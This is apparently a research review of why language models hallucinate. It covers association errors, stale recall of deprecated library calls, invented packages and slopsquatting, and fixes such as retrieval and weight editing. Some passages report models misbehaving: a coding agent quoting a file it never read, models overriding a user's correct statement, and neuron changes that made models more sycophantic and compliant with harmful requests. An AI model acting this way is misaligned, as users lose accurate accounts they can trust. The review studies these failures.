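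Associations drove 16% of Llama's 8,787 wrong answers. The share was about 1% for the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views and about 29% for those with the most. If people mostly ask about well-known subjects, these errors probably make up a larger share of wrong answers in ordinary use than in the test.

Inside the model, the association-driven errors looked much like correct recall. Corrupting the hidden states of the subject's name affected both similarly, but affected the unassociated errors far less. When the researchers trained the model to refuse one type of error while still giving its correct answers, it learned to refuse 82% of the unassociated errors but only 33% of the association-driven ones. The Karpathy answer looks like an association-driven error. If it is, training a model to notice unfamiliar names won't be enough to prevent such answers.

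### Stored facts that the model fails to give

Sometimes a model has stored the right answer and still gives a wrong one. *HACK* (2025) therefore classifies hallucinations by whether the fact is in the model's weights and how certain the model is. Confident errors about stored facts are the most troubling, because neither more training data nor a check for low confidence would obviously help.

Simhi and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors in models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. To test whether a model knew an answer, they gave it three solved examples, asked the question and generated six short answers. One used the most probable token at each step, and the other five were sampled at a temperature of 0.5. Only exact matches with the right answer counted as correct. They then took up to 20,000 questions the model had answered correctly and asked them again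 with a slightly different prompt.

Some of the answers were now wrong. Simhi and colleagues discarded wrong answers that might be synonyms or spelling variants of the correct one, or non-answers, which removed 10 to 45% of the apparent errors. They then measured the model's certainty about the rest in several ways, including the probability of the answer's first token. Depending on the model and the prompt, the model's certainty was above the threshold they set for high certainty in roughly 10 to 40% of these errors.

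The confident errors were also fairly consistent across two different altered prompts. For the instruction-tuned versions of three models, 18 to 36% of the questions that produced confident errors under either prompt did so under both, when the researchers judged certainty by token probability. Random sets of questions would have overlapped by 7 to 11%. The experiment shows that a model can be confidently wrong about something it can recall, but it can't show which features are responsible because it changes only the prompt. Kim and colleagues would call these errors semantic illusions, since another wording brings out the right answer.

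*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) examines the probabilities a model assigns to the first token of its answer. In one example, where the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral, the model gave "Saint" a probability of 24%, "St" 12%, and "C", the start of another accepted name, 13%. Together, the right answers had about half the total probability. But the most probable single token was "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, at 31%, so a program that always picks the most probable token would answer incorrectly.

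In one study, an error counted as a commitment failure if the model assigned a combined probability of at least 20% to the possible first tokens of the right answer. Across nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, such failures made up 16% of wrong answers in the smallest models and 47% in Llama 3.1 70B.

These figures probably overstate how often the right answer was available. In about 80% of the commitment failures, the model wrote a correct first token and then went wrong, for instance by answering Adam Levine instead of Adam Smith. A high probability for "Adam" doesn't show that the model was close to writing "Smith". Cases like the cathedral, where the first token was already wrong, made up only 3 to 10% of all wrong answers.

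In those cases, the probability of the wrong first token rose with model size, from 31% to 57% in the instruction-tuned Qwen models and from 33% to 49% in the Llama ones. In base models of the same sizes, it stayed near 30%. So instruction tuning seems to make larger models more confident in an answer, whether or not it is right. This fits the loss of calibration that OpenAI saw in GPT-4 after reinforcement learning. Size may not explain all of the Qwen trend, though, because the largest model is from an older generation than the others.

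None of these models has more than 72 billion parameters. For frontier models, Yeom and colleagues cite a behavioural study by Calderon and colleagues (2026), which found that the main bottleneck was also recalling facts, not storing them. That supports the general pattern, but it doesn't show that the probabilities inside a frontier model behave the same way.

### Whether models represent falsehood

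A model could make all of these errors without representing any statement as false, and some researchers have looked for such a representation directly. An early experiment, *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (2024), gave a model the same question with a correct answer and with a hallucinated one, then compared the hidden states. The changes in the hidden states carried information about which answer was true.

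It is hard to tell whether such a difference reflects truth or something that usually accompanies it. Using the same question keeps the subject constant, but the correct answer is usually the one the model associates more strongly with that subject. Cheang and colleagues tested methods that detect errors from a model's internal signals. Given a correct answer from Llama and an error not associated with the subject, these methods rated the error as more suspect 86 to 93% of the time. When the error was driven by an association with the subject, the rate fell to 48 to 69%, where guessing would give 50%. The methods seem to have detected mainly whether the model was recalling something about the subject.

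Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that comes somewhat closer to a warning of error. Its activity before the answer begins distinguished wrong answers from right ones about 73% of the time. It is also active on news text such as a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation", so it may represent missing information rather than falsehood. The researchers did not report changing the feature to see whether the answers changed.

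A false statement is also different from an impossible one. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, August 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on 85 statements based on 17 philosophical cases, such as a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. The model had to label each statement as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. It chose the expected label 55% of the time and labelled 58 of the 85 statements paradoxical.

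Lee then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the hidden states just before the answer. On cases left out of its training, it separated coherent from incoherent statements with a balanced accuracy of 79%, where chance is 50%. Classifiers that used only the statement's words or the prompt's length reached at most 54%, so the signal doesn't seem to come from the wording alone. However, Lee wrote all the coherent statements as controls, which could have made them easier to tell apart.

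The probe tested for coherence, not truth. As Lee notes, a false statement can be coherent, and claims with an invented method name or a wrong birthday usually are, so a signal for incoherence would probably miss such errors. The result is also only a correlation in one small model. Lee points out that a model's answers may not depend on the information a probe can read from it.

### Neurons linked to hallucination

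In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched six open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters for neurons that predict wrong answers. They sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions, then kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote the answer. A linear classifier with a penalty on the number of neurons then selected the most useful ones, between 1 and 35 in every 100,000.

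The classifiers were right 70 to 84% of the time on new trivia answers, half of which were wrong. Classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons were right 56 to 68% of the time, so the selected neurons are more informative, but others also carry some of the information. On questions about invented things, the classifiers' accuracy reached 97% for Llama 3.3 70B but was only 43% for Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than chance.

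When Gao and colleagues amplified neurons whose activity predicts errors, the models generally became more compliant. They more often accepted false premises, such as that cats have feathers, gave up correct answers when a user objected, and followed harmful instructions. Suppressing the neurons tended to have the opposite effect. The researchers take this to mean that the neurons promote compliance in general, with made-up answers as one result. The effect was weaker in the larger models and didn't always grow steadily with the strength of the change. The neurons also predicted errors in the base models, so they seem to arise in pretraining.

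In September 2026, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it (*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*). The selected neurons again predicted wrong answers, very well on biomedical questions but only modestly on general web questions. However, 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma were strongly correlated with neurons outside the selected group, and the selection changed considerably when the researchers resampled the training data. The method probably picked a few neurons from many that carry nearly the same information.

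Switching off nine selected neurons in Gemma lowered its trivia accuracy slightly, from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons from the same layers gave 48.2%. Cavus and colleagues count the statistically significant drop as support for a causal role. But if these neurons caused wrong answers, switching them off should have raised accuracy. One possible reason accuracy fell instead is that the scoring treated refusals as wrong, so a more cautious model would have looked less accurate. Another is that Cavus and colleagues switched off every neuron the classifier used, including any linked to correct answers, whereas Gao and colleagues intervened only on neurons linked to wrong ones.

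## How old documentation comes to be quoted as current

A model can recall its training text accurately and still be wrong because the text is out of date. Software libraries are a good place to study this error, stale recall, because their developers change them often and publish a record of the changes. Researchers can use that record to check whether a wrong answer used to be right.

PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, has a function that solves least-squares problems, such as fitting a line to a set of points. In August 2019 the developers deprecated the function's old name, `torch.gels`, in favour of `torch.lstsq`, meaning they advised against using the old name and might later remove it. In June 2021 they deprecated `torch.lstsq` as well and recommended `torch.linalg.lstsq`. Existing programs, tutorials and forum answers mostly kept the old names. Wang, Huang and colleagues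 (2024) trace this history in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* and cite an earlier finding that programmers eventually update only 22% of outdated calls.

Other changes are smaller. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the charting library seaborn, which in version 0.13 replaced the curve-smoothing setting `bw` with two settings, `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives one from the scientific computing library SciPy, which dropped its own name for a histogram function and directed users to the NumPy library instead.

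| Library | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | `torch.lstsq(b, A)` | `torch.linalg.lstsq(A, b)` |
| seaborn | `sns.violinplot(data=d, x="x", y="y", bw=1.5)` | `sns.violinplot(data=d, x="x", y="y", bw_adjust=1.5)` |
| SciPy | `scipy.histogram(values)` | `numpy.histogram(values)` |

In the PyTorch case, the order of the two arguments has also changed, so correcting the name alone isn't enough. Calling a removed function stops the program with an error, but a deprecated function usually still runs, perhaps with a warning, so the person who asked for the code may never notice that it's outdated.

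### Why the commonest version wins

People who ask a model for code seldom say which version of a library they have. Suppose the training text contains 100 examples of a certain task, of which 90 use the old call and 10 the new one, and nothing else in the text tells them apart. The model gives the old call some probability $q$ and the new one $1-q$. Pretraining pushes the average loss down, and here that loss is

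$$L(q) = -0.9\ln q - 0.1\ln(1-q).$$

The expected log loss is lowest where $0.9/q = 0.1/(1-q)$, so the best predictor of this text gives the old call a probability of $q = 0.9$. How often the model then writes the old call depends on the temperature.

| Temperature | Old call in a single answer | Old call in ten answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 88% |
| 0 (always the likeliest token) | 100% | 100% |

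Someone who doubts the answer and asks again will usually get the same one, so checks that compare repeated answers tend to miss the error. The model is calibrated to its training text, 90% of which used the old call. But its probability reflects how common the call was, which is a poor guide to whether the call still works.

Old examples count as much as new ones, so the new call can take years to catch up with the old one. If people publish 20 examples of the new call a year and nobody deletes the old ones, catching up takes four more years. Model developers can shorten this by filtering their data or giving recent text more weight.

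The text around the call also matters. If a certain line of code appears in 45 of the 90 old examples but in only one of the 10 new ones, the old call's probability after that line rises to 45/46, or 98%. If another line appears in nine examples of each kind, the old call's probability after that line falls to 50%. Naming the version in the question should help in the same way, but only if the training text often puts version numbers near the calls they apply to. It probably doesn't, because Python projects commonly list library versions in a separate file.

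The blog post *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* shows models assigning probability to both the current and the outdated height of Mount Bartle Frere in Australia. A 2016 survey measured the mountain at 1,611 metres, but some government websites still give the earlier figure of 1,622. After writing "1,", a version of GPT-3.5 gave "611" a probability of 75% and "622" a probability of 24%. GPT-4o, a later model, gave them 99.3% and 0.7%. Over 500 trials, it wrote the new height 494 times and the old one 6 times.

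When the author put the sentence "There is $1,622 in my bank account" before the question, GPT-4o's probability for the old height rose to 68%. The bank balance didn't affect the answer from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, but that model gave the old height when the author asked for a table of Australian states and their highest points. These models are now old. Nobody outside the companies knows how often each height occurred in the training data, so the test can't show that the probabilities match the frequencies. It does show that a model can have learned both answers, and that an irrelevant detail can change which one a user sees.

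### Why the effective cutoff can be earlier than the stated one

A later knowledge cutoff helps less than one might expect, because newly collected data contains a lot of old text. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, measured this on open models of the time. They took about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. For each version they computed the model's perplexity,

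$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big),$$

which is low when the model gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually follow. After averaging over the articles, they called the month with the lowest perplexity the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

For some models, the effective cutoff was years too early. The RedPajama training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the models best predicted versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia text dated from before 2023.

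"Dated Data" identifies two reasons models learn old versions of a page. Most developers rely on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a crawl from 2023 includes many pages that hold much older text. Developers also run software to remove duplicates, but it often misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbering. Old versions of an article could therefore appear several times in the training data, while the 2023 version usually appeared once. One dataset, RefinedWeb, left out Wikipedia's own website, but models trained on it still predicted Wikipedia text from around January 2020 best, because other sites had copied the articles.

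Three model families did match their stated date. They were trained on the Pile, a collection that deliberately included three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, and their effective cutoff was March 2020. One of them, Pythia, also has a version trained on the same data without the repeats, and its effective cutoff is earlier. This is good evidence for the frequency account, because the effective cutoff changed with the number of copies. Model size did not affect the effective cutoff, at least up to 65 billion parameters, the size of the largest model tested.

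*LLMLagBench* (2025) suggests that the problem remains. It found that several models have more than one partial cutoff, possibly because developers add data at different stages of training. It also warns against asking a model for its own cutoff, because models sometimes give a date that is too early while also making up events from well after their training ended.

*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) examined the library versions that ten models specify when they write code. Each model's median version was 9 to 31 months older than the model's knowledge cutoff. The lag was about 16 months for GPT-5.4. It was longest for Qwen3.5-397B, which had the latest cutoff of the ten, January 2026, but a median version from June 2023. An old version isn't always a mistake, since many projects stay on one deliberately, but a user who sees a cutoff of January 2026 probably wouldn't expect advice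 suited to mid-2023.

### How often models write outdated code

Wang and colleagues made the first broad measurement of how often language models use deprecated functions. They collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight popular Python libraries, then found 28,125 pieces of public code that used one or the other. They cut each piece off just before the call and had seven models write the next line, always taking the most likely token. When a model used either function, it used the deprecated one 25% to 38% of the time, depending on the model.

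That figure depends heavily on the mix of code in the test. About a third of the code came from programs that used the deprecated function, and there the models wrote the deprecated function 70 to 90% of the time. In programs that already used the replacement, they wrote the deprecated one 9 to 18% of the time. A programmer who maintains an old project would therefore see far more outdated suggestions than the overall rate implies, and one who starts a new project would see fewer. The study's rates exclude answers that used neither function, which made up more than three quarters of the total.

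For the six models with public weights, Wang and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two names directly. The deprecated name was more likely in old code and the replacement was more likely in new code, as the frequency account predicts. Larger models did no better. In the CodeGen family, the share of deprecated names rose from 25% in the smallest model to 34% in the largest.

The models wrote deprecated calls at most about 20% of the time for NumPy and scikit-learn, but 50 to 70% of the time for PyTorch. Wang and colleagues suggest that models confuse two functions more often when programmers use both in similar surrounding code, as when a function merely moves to another part of the library. Transformers, the library with the most similar surrounding code, had some of the highest rates. But the pattern doesn't always hold. Old and new seaborn code was as easy to tell apart as old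 and new NumPy code, yet the models used deprecated seaborn calls 20 to 60% of the time.

*Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that models repeat the error when given the same task again. Three small coding models completed code that people had written with the newer functions, three times each at a temperature of 0. For each model, there were more than 900 cases in which all three answers used the deprecated call. For example, a model kept writing `torch.svd` where the original code used its replacement, `torch.linalg.svd`. Agreement between answers is expected at that temperature, so the number of cases in which up-to-date code still led to an outdated call is more informative.

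Both studies used models that are now old or very small. GitChameleon 2.0 tested commercial models from 2025 and named the required version in every question. Each of its 328 problems involves a documented change in one of 26 Python libraries, and a program runs the model's code against tests. In the seaborn problem, GPT-4o-mini used the old `bw` setting even though the question specified version 0.13.0.

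The largest commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved between 48% and 51% of the problems. Misra and colleagues chose versions that most of the models had probably seen in training, so missing data can't be the main explanation for the failures. Reasoning step by step before answering raised the score of OpenAI's o3-mini from 45% to 51% but lowered o1's from 51% to 41%. Showing a model the error message from a failed test helped more, typically raising its score by 10 to 20 percentage points. But a deprecated call that still runs may not produce an error message.

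Misra and colleagues built the test entirely from changes that break programs, so a success rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of ordinary code is out of date. A model can also fail a problem for reasons unrelated to versions. The required version is often old, so an answer can also fail by being too new.

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects by comparing functions that had changed with functions that hadn't. It covered three libraries, PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, through 29 versions, with about 124,000 test items. Depending on the item, the model had to fill in a missing call in real code, name a function from its description, or write out a function's parameters from memory. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all tested without tools or extended reasoning.

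Accuracy hardly depended on the version for functions that had stayed the same, but it fell towards the newest releases for functions that had changed. Even GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on changed functions than on unchanged ones. Among three sizes of Qwen3.5, the larger models scored higher overall but declined just as steeply. How close a release was to the model's knowledge cutoff didn't explain the decline. The frequency account could, since a recent version has had less time to accumulate examples even if it came out long before the cutoff.

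Adding the required version to the prompt made no measurable difference for any of the model families. Adding documentation improved results by 10 to 20 points, though models sometimes still follow what they have memorised instead of the documentation supplied.

LibEvoBench also sorts wrong answers by checking them against the library's history. If the right call is `torch.linalg.lstsq`, a model that writes `torch.linalg.solve` has picked a real function for a different job, one that writes `torch.lstsq` has picked a function from another version, and one that writes `torch.linalg.least_squares` has made a function up. Most wrong function names were real functions for a different job. Mistakes in parameters persistently included some from other versions. So recent models regularly recall outdated code, but this wasn't their most common error in this test.

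A coding agent can look up the installed version before it writes anything. Cipollone and colleagues reply that an agent writes hundreds of calls in one pass and checks only those it has reason to doubt, which wouldn't include an outdated call that still runs. This is plausible, but their benchmark didn't test agents. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 are also not among the strongest models of late 2026, so the gap may have narrowed since.

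### Documentation and packages that never existed

A model can also quote documentation that nobody ever wrote. In *The Most Dangerous Hallucination Is the One That Sounds Right*, the developer Kun Lu describes a case from a healthcare project built with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The project's notes explained that the scheduling system stores calendar columns, not people, so an entry of type "Doctor" is only a column. Lu had forgotten where the notes covered this and asked Claude, which listed four places.

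Three of the four were correct. For the other, Claude named a file and a section and quoted a sentence about "Doctor" entries. The file was real, and the section discussed calendar columns but never mentioned the "Doctor" type. Claude hadn't opened the file before quoting it. When Lu objected, Claude searched the file, confirmed that the quoted sentence was missing and added the documentation.

The frequency account doesn't explain this error. The file belonged to a private project, so the training data is unlikely to have contained the sentence or an older version of it. Lu points out that the tool replaces earlier text with summaries in long conversations, which could have left the model with the gist of the notes but not their wording. Claude gave a similar explanation, writing that it had been "too confident in my recall", but a model's account of its own error is weak evidence of the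 cause. Lu's rule is to look for the step where the agent read the file. A quotation that appears without one needs checking.

Invented packages are easier to count because anyone can look up whether a name exists in the public registries that programmers install packages from, PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code and found that 19.7% of the 2.23 million package names the models recommended didn't exist. Commercial models averaged 5.2% and open ones 21.7%.

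These names could have been stale, belonging to packages that had since disappeared. Spracklen and colleagues tested this with a list of 12,871 packages that were on PyPI between 2020 and 2022 but gone by 2024. Only 133 of them were among the 76,489 different Python names that the models got wrong (0.17%). A larger share, 8.7%, were real JavaScript packages that the models had recommended for Python. Most of the names were not misspellings either, and almost half differed from the nearest real name by at least six characters. Nearly all of the missing names were therefore inventions, or at least had never been on PyPI in the years covered.

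Repeating a question doesn't reveal whether a model's answer is outdated or made up, because many invented answers recur as consistently as outdated ones. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same invented name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. In a separate test, they asked four models whether particular packages were valid. Three could tell their own inventions from real names more than 75% of the time, so they had some relevant information that they hadn't used when writing the code.

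A package name that models repeatedly invent is a security risk, because an attacker can register it and fill the package with malicious code. Anyone who follows the model's advice will then install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the 2024 study's prompts on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the one open model tested, was no worse than the others. The comparison with 2024 is approximate, because Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models to list the packages they needed, whereas Churilov looked only at the code and installation commands.

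All five models invented the same 104 package names, 54 of which are one character away from a real package's name. Churilov suggests that the models learned from the same informal references to packages or overextended the same naming conventions. A list of the shared names was accidentally public for six months, so it was possible to test whether publication attracts attackers. About 1% of the listed names were registered in that time, the same rate as for unpublished names, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect. At least one invented name that was not on the list was later used for a package containing malware.

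Smaller models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some with under two billion parameters, invented an average of 24.7% of their Python packages. The measured rate also depends on what counts as an invented package. Counting Python's standard-library modules as missing packages would have raised the figure to 32.3%. Churilov's first estimates were about a quarter higher than the corrected ones, largely because they included correct code in which a package's name differed from its name in the registry.

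Some wrong package names are hard to classify. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer and flagged 179 of their 823 package recommendations as suspect. Half of the flagged names didn't exist on PyPI. The other half existed, but many weren't the package a programmer would have wanted. One was `haystack`, whose developers now publish it as `haystack-ai`. Another was `pil`, which resembles the name programmers type in their code to use the image library Pillow. The first looks like stale recall and the second like a confusion between two current names. A check that only tests whether the package exists would accept both.

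## Why models may ignore current documentation, and how to correct stale recall

A model's memory of a software library may be years out of date even when it could find the current documentation with one search. The documentation helps only if the model looks it up and follows it, and the model may fail to do either.

### Answering from memory when a search tool is available

*It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, a July 2026 post by the blogger shubhamg, describes tests on Claude models that took about 2,250 calls and cost around $50. The main question was about an episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld* rather than software. In the episode, Jerry takes a lie-detector test because he won't admit to a police officer he is dating that he watches the soap opera *Melrose Place*. His friend George, the show's habitual liar, only gives him a line of advice.

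The blogger had asked about the episode in a hurried, typo-filled message that correctly named Jerry. Claude Opus 4.8 replied that the character was George, invented a girlfriend for him called Gwen, and attributed George's famous line to Jerry. When the blogger sent the same message 30 times with no tools available, Opus 4.8 wrongly corrected it 19 times (63%). Opus 5, which came out the night before the blogger planned to publish, did so twice (7%).

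Opus 4.8 had the right answer stored. When asked plainly which character took the test, it was wrong once in 180 tries. But wording made a large difference. With the claude.ai app's instructions, Opus 4.8 wrongly corrected the original message 47% of the time and a version without the typos 17% of the time. Opus 5 wrongly corrected each version 10% of the time. However, it did worse than Opus 4.8 on the plain question, with 7 wrong answers in 90, six of them at low reasoning effort.

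The blogger then offered each model a web-search tool and recorded whether the model called the tool or started to answer. The blogger ran this test 12 times per model in each of four settings.

| Model | Searched: no app instructions, low effort | Searched: no app instructions, high effort | Searched: app instructions, low effort | Searched: app instructions, high effort | Wrong answers from memory |
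|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | none given |
| Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 92% | 0 of 5 |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 8% | 0 of 35 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 18 of 45 |
| Opus 5 | 8% | 100% | 0% | 17% | 0 of 33 |

Without tools or a hint from the user, Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 36 times out of 36. With tools, it always searched, so a user of the app would probably have got the right answer. Opus 4.8 almost never searched, and 40% of its answers from memory were wrong. Lindsey and colleagues found that a familiar name can stop Claude from declining to answer. Familiarity may also stop a model from searching, though this test can't show that. The app's instructions cut Opus 5's search rate at high effort from 100% to 17%, so whether a model searches can depend on text the user never sees.

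A user's correct statement is also part of the context, so when a model wrongly corrects it, memory is overriding text the model has just read. According to shubhamg, models correct users toward whichever version of a story is easiest to recall, usually the one people retell most. Similarly, models keep using an old function call after it has been replaced because more tutorials contain it. The effect seems to occur only when the model's memory of the correct version is weak and its memory of a competing version is strong. Five well-established facts produced no false corrections in eight tries each, whether the wording was tidy or messy.

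The evidence is narrow. The 63% and 7% figures come from one question, all the systematic data comes from one company's models, and Claude models did most of the grading, with spot-checks by the blogger. In a wider test of eight facts, Opus 4.8 wrongly corrected the user in 6 of 40 answers, all six about sitcoms. The blogger preregistered the study, fixing the predictions and questions before collecting data, but most runs departed from that plan, including the comparison with Opus 5. The blogger never ran a planned comparison with control questions.

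### Having the documentation and still getting it wrong

In April 2026, Ashik and colleagues published a test that put the new information in the prompt, so the models didn't have to search for it. The test used 270 changes that Python libraries had made after December 2023. In 45 cases the library had deprecated or removed a function and named a replacement. In 128 it had changed an existing function's name, parameters or return type, and in 97 it had added a new function. The 11 models were all trained on data from before the changes. Ten were open models with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters, from the CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and DeepSeek-R1 families, and the other was GPT-4o mini.

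Each model was asked to write a short program demonstrating the function. In one condition, the prompt only described the change, such as SciPy's removal of its histogram function. In the other, the prompt also included the function's documentation, with its parameters and usage notes. GPT-5 mini judged whether each program used the update at all, and its verdicts matched human verdicts on 91% of a sample of 1,000. The researchers then ran the programs that used the update in an environment with the exact version of the library.

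With only the description, 75% of the programs used the update, and 43% of those ran. With documentation, 93% used it, and 66% of those ran. The study's counts also show how often a request produced a program that both used the update and ran.

| Kind of change | Description only | With documentation | With documentation, reasoning and a self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecated function | 31% | 73% | 78% |
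| Modified function | 35% | 50% | 59% |
| New function | 33% | 61% | 73% |
| All changes | 34% | 58% | 67% |

Documentation helped most with deprecated functions. The models had probably seen many of the replacements in training. It helped least with modified functions, where often only one parameter had changed, and sometimes made results worse. CodeLlama 13B wrote working programs for 44 of the 128 modified functions from the description alone, but for only 17 when it also had the documentation. For GPT-4o mini, the number fell from 94 to 87.

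Asking a model to reason through the documentation before writing the program made little difference, but asking it to check the program afterwards helped more. The self-check prompt told the model to verify that it had removed the old function, supplied all the new function's required parameters and invented no arguments, and to rewrite the program if any check failed. Among programs that used the update, reasoning and the self-check together raised the share that ran from about 66% to 74%, and most of that gain came from the self-check.

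Ashik and colleagues attribute the remaining failures largely to models falling back on memorised patterns. Their counts only partly support this. Of 2,970 requests in the best condition, 195 produced programs that did not use the update, but only about 32 of those used the old function alone. Another 82 left out the update in some other way. For example, when asked to demonstrate the new function `numpy.unique_values`, GPT-4o mini called the older `numpy.unique` and stored the result in a variable named `unique_values`.

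Another 781 programs used the update but didn't run, and 48% of these failed because of errors unrelated to the update, many of them plain syntax errors. Wrong parameters accounted for 27%, and some of those may have come from memory of the older version. The study didn't test unchanged functions for comparison, so it can't show how many mistakes these models would have made anyway.

The models were weak by 2026 standards. Documentation also helped the newer models that Cipollone and colleagues tested, though not every time. The strongest models of late 2026 probably follow documentation more closely, but neither study tested them.

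### Remedies that leave the weights alone

The easiest remedy is to state the library's version in the prompt, but Cipollone and colleagues found that this made no measurable difference. A version number helps only if the model can recall which calls belong to that version. Installing the older version that the model recalls makes the code more likely to run, but the project then misses later fixes.

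Supplying the documentation works better. A common method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Misra and colleagues built such a system from 536 pieces of documentation. An embedding model turned each piece into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, a search used these numbers to find the closest matches to a problem, and the coding model wrote its answer with those pieces in its prompt. Besides the gains Ashik and Cipollone measured, Ashik and colleagues cite a Rust benchmark in which retrieval raised success by up to 13.5% on functions the models had not seen in training.

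These figures apply when the right page reaches the model. A coding agent that decides when to search benefits only on the calls it checks, and it may rarely check, as Opus 4.8 did. Ashik and colleagues therefore recommend that coding tools fetch the documentation automatically whenever a task involves a library. The programmer then also doesn't have to notice that a function has changed.

Some developers publish documentation written for models, such as an `llms.txt` file, a plain-text guide to a website's most useful pages. These files may help a model find and read the right page once it starts searching, but they don't prompt it to search. None of these experiments tested such files, so their benefit is speculative.

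With project instruction files, usually named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, the model doesn't have to decide to search, because a coding agent normally loads them when it starts work. A line such as "use `torch.linalg.lstsq`, never `torch.lstsq`" puts the correction into the context of every task. This works better for a short list of known problems than for every change in a library's history, and someone has to keep the list up to date.

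*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) warns that an outdated reference in an instruction file can send an agent on a detour. The agent may still finish the task, so a test that scores only the finished code would miss the detour, which shows up in the record of the agent's tool calls. The paper also notes that research on instruction files has generally not tested whether their contents are current.

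Running the code catches calls to functions that no longer exist, and the error messages helped most of the models that Misra and colleagues tested. But it can miss deprecated functions that still work. Python can turn warnings into errors, which makes these outdated calls easier to notice. This works only if the library issues a warning and a test runs the line containing the call.

Wang and colleagues proposed correcting the output instead, with a method called ReplaceAPI. A program scans the model's code for names on a list of deprecated functions. When it finds one, it deletes the name and everything after it, inserts the replacement and lets the model continue. Lin and colleagues tested this on three small models, and about 97% of the completions contained the right function. The method can still fail after the replacement. In one case the program inserted `torch.linalg.eig`, and the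 model extended the name to `torch.linalg.eigvalsh`, which is a different function.

ReplaceAPI works without access to the weights, but it roughly doubled the time per answer. The program also can't show an answer until it is complete. ReplaceAPI corrects only the name, and the whole line matched the original programmer's code only 13 to 23% of the time, although some of the lines that differed may have been acceptable alternatives.

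### Editing the weights

If the old call dominates because of the weights, another approach is to change them. Retraining a model on current code would be slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to change only what it has learned about particular functions. This is called model editing. Suppose $x$ is the code before a call and $y$ is the line that contains the new call. Starting from the weights $W$, the simplest form of editing looks for a change $\Delta$ that makes $y$ more probable:

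$$\min_{\Delta}\; -\log p_{W+\Delta}(y \mid x).$$

It is hard to edit a model to write a new function call without changing what it writes elsewhere. In a study first released in November 2025, Lin and colleagues compared ten editing methods on coding models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. Four of the methods are based on the assumption that a fact is stored in a particular part of the network, and they rewrite it there. Models edited with these four methods produced the new call less than 10% of the time. The methods were designed for facts with a clear subject and answer, such as who the US president is, but the code before a function call has no such clear subject.

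AdaLoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, was the best method for producing the new call. Models edited with it wrote the new call for 98 to 99% of the prompts used in the editing. But on similar code that involved neither function, they wrote the expected call only about half the time.

Lin and colleagues then restricted the edit to certain layers, in a version called AdaLoRA-L. They scored each layer $i$ by how strongly its $n$ editable weights affected the loss $L$ on the new call:

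$$S_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{i,j}}\right)^2.$$

The method edits only layers that score high for the function in question. It skips layers that score high for every function, since these presumably hold general knowledge. This kept the expected call in 80 to 88% of unrelated code. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the models' scores moved by less than one point. A single edit took about four seconds.

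The edits carried over only partly to other programs. In different code that called for the same function, the edited models wrote the new name 74 to 84% of the time, compared with about 97% for ReplaceAPI. Lin and colleagues argue that editing is better at getting the parameters right, and on the prompts used for editing, the edited models matched the whole line far more often than ReplaceAPI. But in different code they matched it 10 to 21% of the time, slightly less than ReplaceAPI, so the advantage may mostly reflect memorised examples.

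### Unlearning the old call

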